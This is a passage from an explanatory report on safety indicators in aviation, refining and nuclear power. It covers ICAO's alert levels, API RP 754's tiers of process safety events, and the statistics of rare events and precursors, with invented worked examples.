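ICAO dropped the acceptable level because states had found it hard to establish. It expects states to need two to five years to develop the skills the replacement requires, partly because it is hard to find meaningful indicators with available data. Thirteen years after Annex 19 first applied in 2013, ICAO is still dealing with basic measurement problems.

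The new guidance is also late. ICAO planned a fifth edition of the manual for the end of 2025, but IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reported that it had been delayed until the first half of 2026. In July 2026 ICAO's website still listed the fourth edition, from 2018.

### One hazard measured in three ways

ICAO divides lagging indicators into those that cover rare, severe outcomes, such as accidents, and those that cover frequent, less severe events, which it also calls precursors. Leading indicators measure the processes an organisation uses to maintain or improve safety.

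ICAO illustrates all three with the runway excursion, in which an aircraft runs off the side or end of a runway. An excursion often follows an unstable approach, for example when the aircraft is still too fast or too high shortly before landing. Airlines train pilots to recognise such an approach and abandon it.

The last column of this table shows ICAO's three indicators for an invented airline with 5,000 landings a month. The rates are also invented. ICAO recommends rates over counts, so it expresses the two event indicators per 1,000 landings.

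| Class | Indicator | What the airline would see |
|---|---|---|
| Severe outcome | Runway excursions per 1,000 landings | At one per million landings, an excursion about every 17 years |
| Precursor | Unstable approaches per 1,000 landings | At 20 per 1,000 landings, 100 a month |
| Process | Share of pilots trained in stable approaches | A new figure whenever a pilot completes the course |

The airline has almost no chance of noticing a change in its excursion rate, but it could notice a change in unstable approaches within a few months. It can track training even more closely, but training is the weakest evidence of how pilots actually fly. Every pilot might complete the course while unstable approaches kept rising, perhaps because controllers were bringing aircraft in too high.

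ICAO regards all of its indicators as equally valid and valuable. But Hopkins ranked failures of controls in real use above measures of activity, and the runway example supports his view. Unstable approaches would show that the training was not working even if the training figure stayed at 100 per cent.

ICAO also claims, wrongly, that linking a precursor to a more serious event "ensures there is a clear correlation between the two". An airline may link unstable approaches with excursions because it has good reason to think that one leads to the other, but only data can show whether the two rise and fall together. ICAO even uses the word "precursor" loosely. Another of its examples is the number of birds detected by radar, which shows how many birds are in the area but not whether any aircraft came near one.

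### Targets and alert levels

A target is a value that an organisation plans to reach. ICAO gives the example of an organisation that recorded 100 runway excursions per million movements (take-offs and landings) in 2018 and wants to halve that rate by 2022. The organisation sets yearly targets of fewer than 78, 64 and 55 on the way to 50.

ICAO advises organisations to watch the trend in some indicators without setting a target. If an airline sets a maximum number of safety reports, for example, its staff may stop reporting, and if it sets a minimum, they may report trivial matters to reach it.

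An alert level, which ICAO also calls a trigger, is a threshold that prompts someone to investigate. Annex 19 does not require one for every indicator. ICAO suggests setting the level by adding one or more standard deviations, a measure of how widely the past values were spread, to the indicator's average over the past period. ICAO's worksheet *Alert levels calculation* uses three levels, set at one, two and three standard deviations above the average.

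Suppose the invented airline recorded these monthly rates of unstable approaches per 1,000 landings last year:

19, 17, 21, 23, 20, 18, 22, 17, 21, 19, 23, 20

The 12 monthly values add up to 240, so the average is 20. To find the standard deviation, the airline subtracts 20 from each value, squares the differences and adds them up, which gives 48. It divides by 12 to get 4 and takes the square root, which is 2. This year's alert levels are therefore 22, 24 and 26.

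| Month this year | Rate | Highest alert level crossed |
|---|---|---|
| January | 21 | None |
| February | 23 | First |
| March | 25 | Second |
| April | 27 | Third |

ICAO suggests matching the levels to the urgency of the response and the seniority of the managers who decide on it. The airline might have its safety manager look into February's figure and bring April's to the chief executive. Crossing a level only obliges them to consider the matter. The NRC's Action Matrix is much stricter, because it sets out in advance what a plant and its inspectors must do.

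The first level will produce false alarms. Last year's rate was 23 in two separate months, so the airline would have crossed this level twice in the year it used to define normal variation. If monthly rates follow a bell curve, chance alone would produce about that many crossings. In ICAO's worksheet, the yearly rates are 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, which puts the first level at 3.5, the same as the rate in two of the four years. Four values are also too few to estimate normal variation reliably.

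### What an airline's own past cannot show

The method compares an airline only with itself. If a second airline's monthly rates last year were each 40 higher than the first airline's, they would average 60 and, with the same spread, give alert levels of 62, 64 and 66. The second airline would cross none of these in a month with 59 unstable approaches per 1,000 landings, while the first would cross its highest level at 27. The calculation would not show that the second airline had been doing badly all along.

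The method is also more lenient when past rates vary widely, as ICAO acknowledges. If the first airline's rates had averaged 20 with a standard deviation of 6, its alert levels would have been 26, 32 and 38, and April's rate of 27 would have crossed only the first.

A slow decline is harder still to catch if the airline recalculates its levels every year. Suppose its average rate rises by one each year, from 20 to 30 over ten years, while the standard deviation stays at 2. If the monthly rates followed a bell curve, they would cross the first level in about four months of each year instead of two, and would rarely cross the others. Unstable approaches would become 50 per cent more common over the decade with little alarm. A target can expose this drift. A sample scheme from the TCAA, Tanzania's aviation regulator, recalculates alert levels every year or two but also includes a target, such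 as a 5 per cent improvement in the average each year. An airline with a rising average would miss that target every time.

The method also relies on present conditions resembling past ones, so it offers little protection against a hazard introduced by a new aircraft, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX.

The NRC's scram thresholds are relative too, but they compare each plant with the American industry of the 1990s. On a shared scale like that, the second airline would have stood out immediately. ICAO itself cautions that engineers designed alert levels for purely technical systems such as aircraft engines, which produce large amounts of data, and that the levels are less reliable where people's behaviour matters.

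### Reports, recorded flight data and the protection of sources

States must run a mandatory reporting system and a voluntary one to collect what the mandatory system misses. Airlines also get data directly from their aircraft, which record speed, height and many other values throughout a flight. An analyst can search these recordings for every approach that broke the airline's limits, whether or not the pilots reported it.

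Flight recordings and pilot reports complement each other. A recording might show that an aircraft was 15 knots too fast at 500 feet, and the pilot's report might explain that a controller had changed the runway at the last minute. Recordings are clearly better for counting unstable approaches, because the count does not depend on anyone's willingness to report. The count still varies with the limits an airline uses to define an unstable approach. An airline that counts only approaches at least 15 knots too fast will have a lower rate than one that counts from 10 knots, even if their pilots fly identically.

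Counts of reports are harder to interpret. ICAO warns that staff may under-report after a change in working practices until they accept the change, and that new rules on protecting sources may lead to over-reporting. It also lists increased reporting as an example of a good safety objective. An airline that meets this objective will record more events even if its flights are no more dangerous, much as American mines recorded more near misses in the year after a death.

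People are unlikely to report their own mistakes if an employer or prosecutor can use the reports against them. Annex 19 therefore requires states to protect voluntary reports and the people and organisations that provide them, and recommends the same for mandatory reports. Under ICAO's rules, states must not allow anyone to use protected data in disciplinary, civil or criminal proceedings, or to release it to the public, unless an exception applies. A designated authority may make an exception where the facts suggest gross negligence, wilful misconduct or a crime, or where justice or safety requires the release and the benefits outweigh the likely loss of future reports. States may still use the data to correct a danger.

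Because of this protection, outsiders can seldom check an airline's figures as they can check a reactor's scram rate on the NRC's website. States with freedom-of-information laws must exempt voluntary safety reports from them. When a state releases data under an exception, it must remove identities, summarise or combine the data, or else comply with privacy law. WANO made a similar trade-off when it kept plants' results among its members. Recorded flight data reduces the dependence on people reporting candidly, but only for events that instruments can detect.

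### The Indicator Catalogue and the state audit score

ICAO's online Indicator Catalogue is an optional common list of 22 indicators, which draws on the work of regulators, companies and international organisations. The indicators include accident rates, long landings, landings with a tailwind, and alarms from the systems that warn pilots of other aircraft or the ground. Three, such as how directly aircraft fly to their destinations, measure efficiency more than safety. ICAO invites organisations to adapt the indicators to their own operations, and states that listing an indicator does not imply endorsement.

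The catalogue includes neither unstable approaches nor pilot training, the two measures that ICAO's manual links to runway excursions. The nearest entry is missed approaches, in which the crew abandon a landing and climb away. Abandoning the landing is the correct response to an unstable approach, so the number could rise because more approaches are going wrong or because more crews are responding correctly.

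The first entry in the catalogue is effective implementation, a score for states. Auditors from ICAO's Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme work through a standard list of questions about how a state supervises its aviation. The score is the percentage of applicable questions on which the state is satisfactory.

The questions cover eight "critical elements" of oversight:

- aviation law
- detailed regulations
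- government bodies with enough staff and money
- qualified inspectors
- technical guidance
- licensing
- surveillance of companies
- resolution of safety problems

The score applies one method to every state, so it allows comparisons between states that self-chosen indicators do not. But it measures a state's capacity to oversee aviation, not how safely aircraft fly there. A state can have sound laws and well-trained inspectors while one of its airlines becomes less safe. A plain percentage can also hide a serious gap, as the WANO index can. A state with hardly any inspectors could still score well if its laws, regulations and guidance were in order.

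ICAO has written more audit questions about safety programmes and safety management systems, and planned to try them in two audits in 2025. Auditors can use such questions to check whether a state has indicators and uses them, which is easier to judge than whether the indicators are the right ones.

### Local fit against comparability

ICAO has good reasons to let organisations choose their own indicators. A flight school, an engine manufacturer and an air traffic control centre share few hazards, whereas the NRC oversees fewer than a hundred reactors that do the same job. An airline that flies to short mountain runways needs to watch its landings more closely than one that uses only large airports. An airline can also replace an indicator that is no longer useful. ICAO advises organisations to reconsider any indicator that always gives the same value.

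This freedom also lets organisations choose poor indicators. ICAO tells them to choose what matters most, but expects them to begin with whatever is easy to count. An airline may prefer an indicator on which it already does well, and a regulator with few specialists may not notice. Two airlines that track unstable approaches may also define them differently, so the regulator cannot tell which airline is doing worse.

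The lack of common definitions also makes the indicators hard to test. Suppose twenty airlines, each the size of the invented one, average one runway excursion per million landings. Together they would have about twelve excursions in ten years, which might be just enough to start testing whether airlines with more unstable approaches also have more excursions. A single airline would have too few excursions to test this, and the twenty could not reliably combine their records unless they all counted unstable approaches the same way.

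States could get much of both advantages by standardising definitions while letting each organisation choose its own indicators and targets. Amendment 2 takes a step towards this by requiring states to align the categories they use to classify reports, but that requirement does not cover the limits that airlines apply to their recorded flight data.

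## How refineries and chemical plants are measured: the four tiers of API RP 754

Oil refiners and petrochemical companies went further than ICAO towards common definitions. They agreed on what counts as a serious event, so that counts could be compared between companies, and let each plant choose its own measures for less serious events.

They did this under pressure after the Texas City explosion, which killed 15 people and injured 180. In March 2007 the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, recommended that API and the United Steelworkers union write a national standard for process safety indicators. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022) gives three reasons: BP and the rest of the industry typically judged their safety by slips, trips and falls; no standard set of process safety indicators existed; and companies published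 almost nothing about process safety at their sites. Some companies had their own measures, but API (2024) acknowledges in a slide presentation that their definitions varied and that the industry could not tell whether it was improving.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of AIChE, had started work on common definitions in 2006. According to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics* (2018), these became the basis of API RP 754. API published RP 754 in April 2010 and revised it in 2016, 2021 and August 2026. The CSB closed its recommendation in 2022 as an "acceptable alternative". It was satisfied with the content but had wanted regulators, environmental groups, community leaders and scientists on the drafting committee, and none of these groups had taken part.

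### What puts an event in Tier 1 or Tier 2

Both upper tiers consist of losses of primary containment, which are unplanned or uncontrolled releases of material from the vessel or pipe meant to hold it. The walled area around a storage tank is secondary containment, so a spill that stays inside the wall still counts. Even a release of steam or compressed air counts if it injures someone.

A release is Tier 1 if it meets any of the Tier 1 tests below, and Tier 2 if it meets only a Tier 2 test. The tests come from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022).

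| Result of the release | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to an employee or contractor | Death, or an injury that costs at least one day of work | Any other recordable injury, such as one that needs more than first aid |
| Harm to anyone else | Death or admission to hospital | None |
| Effect on the community | Officials order people to evacuate or stay indoors, even as a precaution | None |
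| Fire or explosion | Direct cost of $100,000 or more | Direct cost of $2,500 or more |
| Unignited release | At least the Tier 1 quantity within an hour | At least the Tier 2 quantity within an hour |
| Discharge from a pressure-relief system, or emissions beyond a permit | At least the Tier 1 quantity within an hour, with one of four complications | At least the Tier 2 quantity within an hour, with one of the same four |

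The last row has an extra condition because engineers design relief valves to discharge safely. A large discharge counts only if liquid rains out of it, if it reaches a place where it could endanger people, if workers on site have to evacuate or shelter, or if officials take a step such as closing a road.

The quantities depend on how dangerous the material is. These are four of the eight groups, in kilograms:

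| Material | Tier 1 outdoors | Tier 1 indoors | Tier 2 outdoors | Tier 2 indoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substances most toxic to breathe | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Flammable gases | 500 | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| Highly flammable liquids, such as toluene | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Less flammable liquids, such as kerosene | 2,000 | 200 | 200 | 100 |

The indoor limits are lower because a confined vapour is more dangerous and people are closer to it.

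These limits come from the third edition, which companies used to report their 2025 figures. According to API (2026), the fourth edition adjusts the cost limits for inflation and changes how companies assess the hazard of unignited releases, so some events close to a limit may now fall into a different tier.

API does not count personal safety incidents, including office fires, laboratory accidents, and falls unrelated to a release. CCPS gives the example of a worker who falls from a ladder beside a process unit and misses a day of work. The fall counts if escaping chemicals caused it, but not merely because it happened near the unit.

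### One leak, step by step

Suppose that the seal on an outdoor pump fails and 1,200 kg of toluene, a flammable solvent, leaks out at a steady rate over two hours. It does not ignite. One worker gets some on her arm and needs only first aid. Under the third edition, her employer would classify the leak like this:

1. The pump is part of the process, so the leak is within the standard's scope. A spill from a lorry driving past the unit would not be.
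2. Nobody lost a day of work or needed more than first aid, nothing burned, and officials gave no orders to the neighbours. Only the quantity can put the leak in Tier 1 or Tier 2.
3. Toluene is a highly flammable liquid, so the outdoor limits are 1,000 kg for Tier 1 and 100 kg for Tier 2.
4. The leak released 600 kg in any one hour, which makes it a Tier 2 event, although the total was over 1,000 kg.

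Small changes in the circumstances would have made this leak a Tier 1 event. If the pump had been inside a building, the leak would have passed the indoor limit of 100 kg. It would also have been Tier 1 if a fire chief had told nearby residents to stay indoors in case the wind changed. If the engineers had been unable to work out how long the leak lasted, CCPS guidance would have told them to assume one hour, and the whole 1,200 kg would have counted. If only 80 kg had escaped over the two hours, the leak would have fallen below Tier 2.

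Rules this detailed help make the count reliable. The standard includes about 100 worked examples, which API thinks may be the part that companies use and value most. Still, for liquids like toluene, a company may use either 1,000 kg or 7 barrels as the Tier 1 limit, which API admits are not exactly equivalent. Seven barrels of toluene weigh about 965 kg, so a company that measures by volume would put a 980 kg leak in Tier 1, while one that measures by weight would put it in Tier 2. API asks each company to choose one unit and keep to it, which makes the company's own trend consistent but doesn't make its counts consistent with those of other companies.

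### Tiers 3 and 4

A Tier 3 event challenges the plant's safeguards and moves some way towards harm, but has no Tier 1 or Tier 2 consequence. API's examples are:

- a process that goes outside its safe operating limits
- a demand on a safety system, such as a relief valve that opens
- an inspection that finds a pipe or vessel outside acceptable limits
- a release too small for Tier 2

Most of these are precursors in the sense used earlier. The inspection result is different because a pipe may have been corroded for years, and the record gives only the date of the inspection.

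Tier 4 covers what API calls operating discipline and management systems, the routine work that keeps safeguards in order. A plant might track the share of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule, the share of staff with up-to-date training, or the number of overdue repairs. It might also check whether people follow the permit rules before starting hazardous work, and whether engineers review plant changes before making them.

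API classes Tiers 1 and 2 as lagging indicators and Tiers 3 and 4 as leading. CCPS draws the four tiers as a triangle with Tier 1 at the top, but warns that the line between Tiers 3 and 4 is indistinct. The drawing is not evidence that a plant with fewer events near the bottom will have fewer at the top, though readers may infer this from it.

API requires companies that follow the standard to have indicators in both lower tiers, but it does not define them because it considers them too specific to each plant's type, age and history. The NRC rejected two similar measures for reactors. One objection was that definitions of "on time" differ, which matters little if a plant compares itself only with its own past. The other was that completing training does not prove competence, which applies equally to refineries.

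### The British alternative: a pair of measures for each safeguard

HSE's 2006 guide, HSG254, organises indicators by safeguard rather than by event, and gives each safeguard a leading and a lagging indicator. For the storage tank's cut-off switch, the leading indicator could be tests done on time, and the lagging indicator could be failures during a real filling.

The two figures are more useful together. If every test is on time and the switch still fails, the test is probably missing the fault. If tests are overdue and the switch has not failed, the plant may only have been lucky that the switch wasn't needed. API's tiers would separate these figures, with the overdue tests in Tier 4 and the failure in Tier 3, or in Tier 2 or 1 if enough liquid escaped. A manager who looked only at the Tier 3 total would know that something was challenging the plant's safeguards, but not which safeguard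 was getting worse.

Each plant chooses HSE's pairs of indicators to suit its own equipment, so they can't be used to compare plants across the industry. Counts of Tier 1 events allow that comparison, but they give little information about why the events happened.

A company can use both methods, since RP 754 leaves the contents of Tiers 3 and 4 open and HSE's pairs would fit there. API reports that HSE commented favourably on the draft standard. Oil and gas producers have already combined the two methods. SPE's *Revised Report From IOGP Focuses on Process-Safety KPIs* describes how their international association adopted API's 2016 revisions in a guide whose stated purpose is to assess the health of barriers.

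### From events to a rate

For each of the upper tiers, a company calculates:

rate = events × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

The 200,000 hours are roughly what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A site with two Tier 1 events in four million hours has a rate of 2 × 200,000 ÷ 4,000,000, or 0.10. Companies may use 1,000,000 hours instead, which gives the same site a rate of 0.50, so readers comparing two companies' reports have to check which multiplier each used.

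The rate for American refineries in 2025 was 0.0574, so this site looks almost twice as bad as its industry. With one fewer event, its rate would have been 0.05 and it would have looked better than average.

Hours worked include contractors' hours but exclude major construction projects, whose hours could far exceed the normal figure. API considered other denominators, such as the amount of material a plant processes, but chose hours because companies already had the data, the measure had some bearing on harm, and it suited many kinds of plant. Hours worked are still an odd denominator for leaks because they depend on how many people are present, whereas the NRC divides scrams by the hours the reactor runs. If the site in the example cut its workforce by a quarter and again had two Tier 1 events, its rate would rise from 0.10 to 0.13. The rise would be the same whether the owner had cut office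 staff or maintenance crews, although the effects on safety would be very different.

The American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), another trade association, publishes both Tier 1 events and hours worked. Refineries reported 102 events in 2019 and 85 in 2020, a drop of 17 per cent. Hours worked also fell by 17 per cent, so the rate hardly changed. In 2021 events rose by 13 per cent to 96 while hours fell by another 10 per cent, so the rate rose by a quarter. Whether the count or the rate better describes the danger depends on how much the refineries were running, which neither series records.

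### Severity weighting

A plain count gives all Tier 1 events equal weight. The Texas City explosion would have counted as one event, and so would a leak of 1,000 kg of toluene that evaporated without hurting anyone.

API has companies give each Tier 1 event a severity weight based on harm to people, the direct cost of any fire or explosion, the amount of material released in an hour, the effect on the community and off-site environmental damage. Weighting was optional in the 2016 edition and became compulsory in 2021. A company can calculate a severity rate by using the total weight in place of the number of events.

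Suppose two plants each have two Tier 1 events in four million hours. On an invented severity scale, the first plant's events each have a weight of 1, and the second plant's have weights of 1 and 30. Both plants have an event rate of 0.10, but their severity rates are 0.10 and 1.55.

The severity rate describes the damage better than the count does, but it is probably a worse guide to the condition of the plant. Whether a vapour cloud kills anyone depends partly on who is nearby, and one bad event can dominate the total for years. The count is more useful to look at first for managers who want to know how often their equipment fails to hold its contents.

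### What outsiders can see

API collects data on Tier 1 and Tier 2 events from companies every year and considers both tiers suitable for public reporting. It does not collect data on Tiers 3 and 4, which it intends for use inside the company. A plant with tight operating limits would record more Tier 3 events than one with loose limits, even if it were safer, so publishing the two plants' Tier 3 counts side by side would mislead people.

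The CSB had asked for "leading and lagging indicators for nationwide public reporting", and in 2022 it accepted that the standard provides them. But API itself classifies both public tiers, Tier 1 and Tier 2, as lagging. These positions are consistent only if a Tier 2 event counts as a leading indicator of a Tier 1 event. Hopkins complained about this relative use of "leading".

API's public summary also contains only totals for the industry. Each participating company receives a private report comparing it with the others. Companies may publish their own rates, but people who live beside a refinery can't use API's summary to see how that refinery is doing, whereas the NRC's website shows this for each reactor. RP 754 also has no equivalent of the Action Matrix. The limits in the standard determine what a company counts, but a high rate does not trigger any set response.

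### The standard's own conditions for a valid statistic

API wants its indicators to be statistically valid at one or more levels (industry, company or single plant). According to API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2021), this requires "a consistent definition, a minimum data set size, a normalization factor" (a denominator) and "a relatively consistent reporting pool".

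An indicator can therefore satisfy the standard without being valid for any single plant, and the Tier 1 count probably isn't valid at that level. In 2025, 92 American refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events, fewer than one each. Adding the 182 Tier 2 events brings the average to just under three, which is still very few for judging whether a plant did worse this year than last. API warns that year-to-year changes are not usually reliable even for all the refineries combined, so it publishes five-year averages.

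The set of refineries that report has also changed. For 2011, the first full year, API had data from 75 refineries with 165 Tier 1 events, a rate of 0.1232. AFPM had data from 105 refineries with 225 events, a rate of 0.1553. If API's refineries were all among AFPM's and the two associations counted events the same way, the 30 that reported only to AFPM had a rate more than four times as high as the 75 that reported to both. By 2019 the two associations published the same figures. But a voluntary survey can evidently miss some of the worst performers, and the industry's reported rate may rise when they join, even if no plant has become more dangerous.

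### The published record to 2025

The table shows selected years from API's series for American refineries.

| Year | Refineries | Tier 1 events | Tier 1 rate | Tier 2 events | Tier 2 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 75 | 165 | 0.1232 | 359 | 0.2681 |
| 2015 | 95 | 147 | 0.0952 | 290 | 0.1878 |
| 2020 | 101 | 85 | 0.0612 | 182 | 0.1311 |
| 2024 | 94 | 90 | 0.0654 | 234 | 0.1699 |
| 2025 | 92 | 77 | 0.0574 | 182 | 0.1356 |
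| Average, 2021–2025 | 95 | 88 | 0.0655 | 216 | 0.1605 |

Both rates are well below their 2011 level, but the size of the improvement depends on the starting year. In its *Health & Safety* report, AFPM claims that Tier 1 rates have halved over the last decade. Its table shows that the refinery rate fell by 56 per cent between 2011 and 2022, but by 31 per cent if measured from 2012.

API reports that the Tier 1 rolling average has fallen 33 per cent since 2012. The 2012 average covers only two years, including 2011, the worst on record. Since 2015, when API first had five years of data, the average has fallen 26 per cent. Some of the decline coincided with a change in the definitions in 2016.

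AFPM's five-year average Tier 1 event rate for petrochemical plants also fell, from 0.0978 in 2015 to 0.0689 in 2022, slightly above the refineries' 0.0648.

Most of the improvement came before 2020. The refineries' five-year average for Tier 1 rose from 0.0606 in 2020 to 0.0655 in 2025, while the average for Tier 2 barely changed. API describes this as a plateau.

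## What event counts can show in theory

API warns against reading much into a one-year change in serious leaks, even for all American refineries combined. Such a change may be due to chance. Analysts can use simple probability theory to calculate how many events they need to tell a real change from chance, and to see how little a record without accidents can prove. Precursors supply some of the missing information, but only if analysts know how likely each one was to become an accident.

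### How much a clean record proves

Suppose accidents happen at random, at an average rate of r a year. The probability of having none in T years is e^(−rT), where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a long clean record becomes. Statisticians usually reject any rate at which a record this clean would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. At the borderline e^(−rT) = 0.05, so rT is almost exactly 3, and the highest rate that remains plausible is:

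upper bound = 3 ÷ T

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a paper for surgeons, credits the rule of three to the Canadian statistician Hanley, who published it in 1983. Under this rule, a surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can be 95 per cent confident that the risk of death is no more than about 3 per cent, which falls far short of showing that the operation is safe.

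No American reactor has suffered core damage since the Reactor Oversight Process began in 2000. There were 94 operating reactors in early 2025, according to Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025), and the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) lists 13 closures and four starts or restarts since 2000. The fleet therefore averaged just under 100 reactors and ran for about 2,400 reactor-years. The upper bound on the rate of core damage is 3 ÷ 2,400, or 1 in 800 a year. The NRC's threshold for a red indicator is a rise of 1 in 10,000 a year, so the record cannot rule out a risk twelve times that size. Ruling out a risk of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 reactor-years without core damage, which is more than three centuries with the present fleet. For a single reactor with 25 years free of core damage,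 the bound is about 1 in 8 a year.

| True core damage frequency | Expected cases in 2,400 reactor-years | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 a year | 0.24 | 79% |
| 1 in 2,400 a year | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 1,000 a year | 2.4 | 9% |
| 1 in 800 a year | 3 | 5% |

The clean record is still evidence for a lower frequency, because it is nearly nine times as likely at a true frequency of 1 in 10,000 as at 1 in 1,000. Anyone who thought the two equally plausible in 2000 should now strongly favour the lower one.

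In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that people who adopt the upper bound as a cautious estimate may make worse decisions. An agency that did this for every hazard that had not caused an accident would spend most on the hazards with the shortest records, whether or not they were the most dangerous. Winkler and colleagues, who consider it "better to be candid than conservative", recommend a Bayesian calculation, which combines the record with a "prior", an estimate based on everything else the analyst knows. But when no accident has happened, the result depends heavily on the prior, and even priors that statisticians design to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice.

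### How many events it takes to see a change

Where accidents do happen, an analyst may want to know whether a new safety measure has reduced them. Suppose she compares equal periods before and after the measure. If the measure did nothing, each event was equally likely to fall in either period. If it halved the rate, each event had a two-in-three chance of falling in the earlier period. Telling these cases apart is like telling a fair coin from one that lands heads two times in three.

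She accepts a 5 per cent risk of announcing an improvement that never happened, and wants an 80 per cent chance (the power of the test) of detecting a real halving. Let n be the total number of events in the two periods.

- If nothing changed, the earlier period has n/2 events on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5√n. Chance alone takes it more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average only 5 per cent of the time. She therefore announces an improvement if the earlier period has more than n/2 + 0.82√n events.
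- If the rate halved, the earlier period has 2n/3 events on average, with a standard deviation of 0.47√n. To pass her line 80 per cent of the time, this average must lie 0.84 standard deviations above it, so 2n/3 = n/2 + 0.82√n + 0.40√n.
- That simplifies to n/6 = 1.22√n, so √n is about 7.3 and n is about 54.

She needs about 36 events before the measure and 18 after it. These figures come from approximating the distribution of the counts with a bell curve. Exact methods for comparing two rates, such as those in Scholz (2007), give slightly less than 80 per cent power here, because events come in whole numbers.

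By the same reasoning, detecting a decline in safety that doubles the event rate takes about 18 events before the change and 36 after. Smaller changes require far more events. Detecting a one-fifth fall in the rate takes about 277 events before the change and 222 after.

How long this takes depends on what the analyst counts. The Flight Safety Foundation's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 110.2 airliner accidents a year worldwide in the five years to 2024, including 11.8 fatal ones. The table also includes API's refinery figures for 2025 and the invented airline with 100 unstable approaches a month.

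| What the analyst counts | Events a year | Time to collect 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable approaches, invented airline | 1,200 | 11 days |
| All airliner accidents, worldwide | 110.2 | 4 months |
| Tier 1 events, all American refineries | 77 | 6 months |
| Fatal airliner accidents, worldwide | 11.8 | 3 years |
| Tier 1 and 2 events, one average refinery | 2.8 | 13 years |
| Tier 1 events, one average refinery | 0.84 | 43 years |

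The period after the change must be as long as the period before it. A manager who halved the rate of Tier 1 events at an average refinery would need 86 years of records to show it. If a long history had already established the old rate, she would need only a new period long enough for about 20 events to be expected at that rate, but at this refinery that is still 24 years.

The same coin-flip comparison is a quick way to check published figures. Tier 1 events at American refineries fell from 90 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. If a fair coin assigned each of these 167 events to one of the two years, the expected count for each year would be 83.5, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The 2024 figure is one standard deviation above that, so the drop could easily be chance.

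An analyst who cannot wait for more events can either pool many sites or count smaller events. Pooling hides a site that is getting worse, and smaller events may have little to do with the accident she wants to prevent.

### What precursors add

A precursor is worth more than a simple count if the analyst can estimate how close it came to an accident. For each precursor, let p be the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. Then:

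expected accidents = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … , with one term for each precursor

Suppose 100 storage tanks operate for ten years without an explosion, but the precursors below occur. They belong to three separate paths to an explosion. The numbers are invented.

| Precursor | Number | Chance that each would end in an explosion | Expected explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overfilling sets off the alarm | 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.05 |
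| A corroded pipe leaks | 5 | 1 in 100 | 0.05 |
| A lorry breaks a pipe | 1 | 1 in 10 | 0.10 |
| Total | 56 | | 0.20 |

The tanks have operated for a combined 1,000 tank-years without an explosion. By the rule of three, that fact alone excludes only rates above 1 in 333 per tank-year. The precursors give an estimate of 0.2 explosions in 1,000 tank-years, or 1 in 5,000 per tank-year.

The additional information comes from the probabilities, which somebody has to supply. If the broken pipe really had a 1 in 2 chance of causing an explosion, the total would be 0.6 and the estimate would triple. The broken pipe also accounts for half of the original total, and a break like that might easily not have happened in those ten years, or might have happened twice.

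The formula is correct only if the analyst counts each path at one fixed stage. Suppose one alarm in ten leads to a leak and one leak in ten leads to an explosion. A hundred alarms then mean one expected explosion. If the analyst instead grades each event by how far it went, she gets 90 alarms at 1 in 100 and 10 leaks at 1 in 10, which add up to 1.9 expected explosions. She has counted almost every explosion twice, because each alarm's probability already includes the chance of a leak.

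### How the NRC calculates the probabilities

The NRC has estimated these probabilities for American reactors since shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The year before the accident, a committee reviewing the agency's 1975 study of reactor risk had recommended that analysts apply the study's methods to precursors. The NRC set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in response to the recommendation and the accident.

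The work starts from the event reports that plants must file. As the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains, a contractor compares each report with a list of criteria, such as a scram with complications or the failure of an emergency generator. This step removes about 85 per cent of the reports. An analyst reviews the rest and drops those that a simple calculation shows to be minor. For each remaining event, the analyst adjusts that plant's risk model to match what happened, marking the equipment that failed as failed and leaving equipment that worked with its usual chance of failing. A second analyst checks the result, and if the event qualifies as a precursor, the plant's owner has 30 days to comment.

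If something disrupted the plant, the result is a conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have led to core damage. If equipment was merely out of order, the result is how much the probability of core damage rose while it was unavailable. An event normally counts as a precursor if the result is at least 1 in 1,000,000, as "important" if it is at least 1 in 10,000, and as "significant" if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

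In 2024 plants filed 165 reports, of which 24 remained after the first screening and nine were found to be precursors. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists a tenth, identified through an inspection. The threshold for counting a disruption as a precursor varies by plant. A transformer fire that year at the Waterford plant in Louisiana carried a core damage probability of 6 in 1,000,000 but did not count as a precursor, because the threshold there was 18 in 1,000,000.

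This method combines faults that overlap, whereas the NRC's grading of inspection findings normally treats each deficiency separately. Suppose a generator fails a monthly test and turns out not to have worked since the previous test, and the plant's other generator was in maintenance for five of those days. Each outage alone might be minor, but together they left the plant without a working generator for five days.

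A storm at the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa in August 2020 shows what goes into one of these numbers. Winds of more than 100 miles an hour damaged all six of the plant's outside power supplies, and the reactor went into emergency shutdown. Both emergency generators ran, although operators had to bypass a strainer clogged with debris in the water supply that cooled one of them. Outside power took about 25 hours to return. The NRC's *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho* (2021) puts the probability of core damage at 8 in 10,000. About a third of that comes from a sequence that did not occur, in which both generators fail, both high-pressure cooling systems fail and nobody restores power within 30 minutes.

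That figure takes into account the portable pumps and generators that the plant keeps for emergencies. Without them, the probability would have been about ten times as large, the highest for any American reactor since 1985. The NRC had little data on how reliably such equipment works, so its analysts used their judgement and reasonably assumed that it would fail three times as often as permanent equipment.

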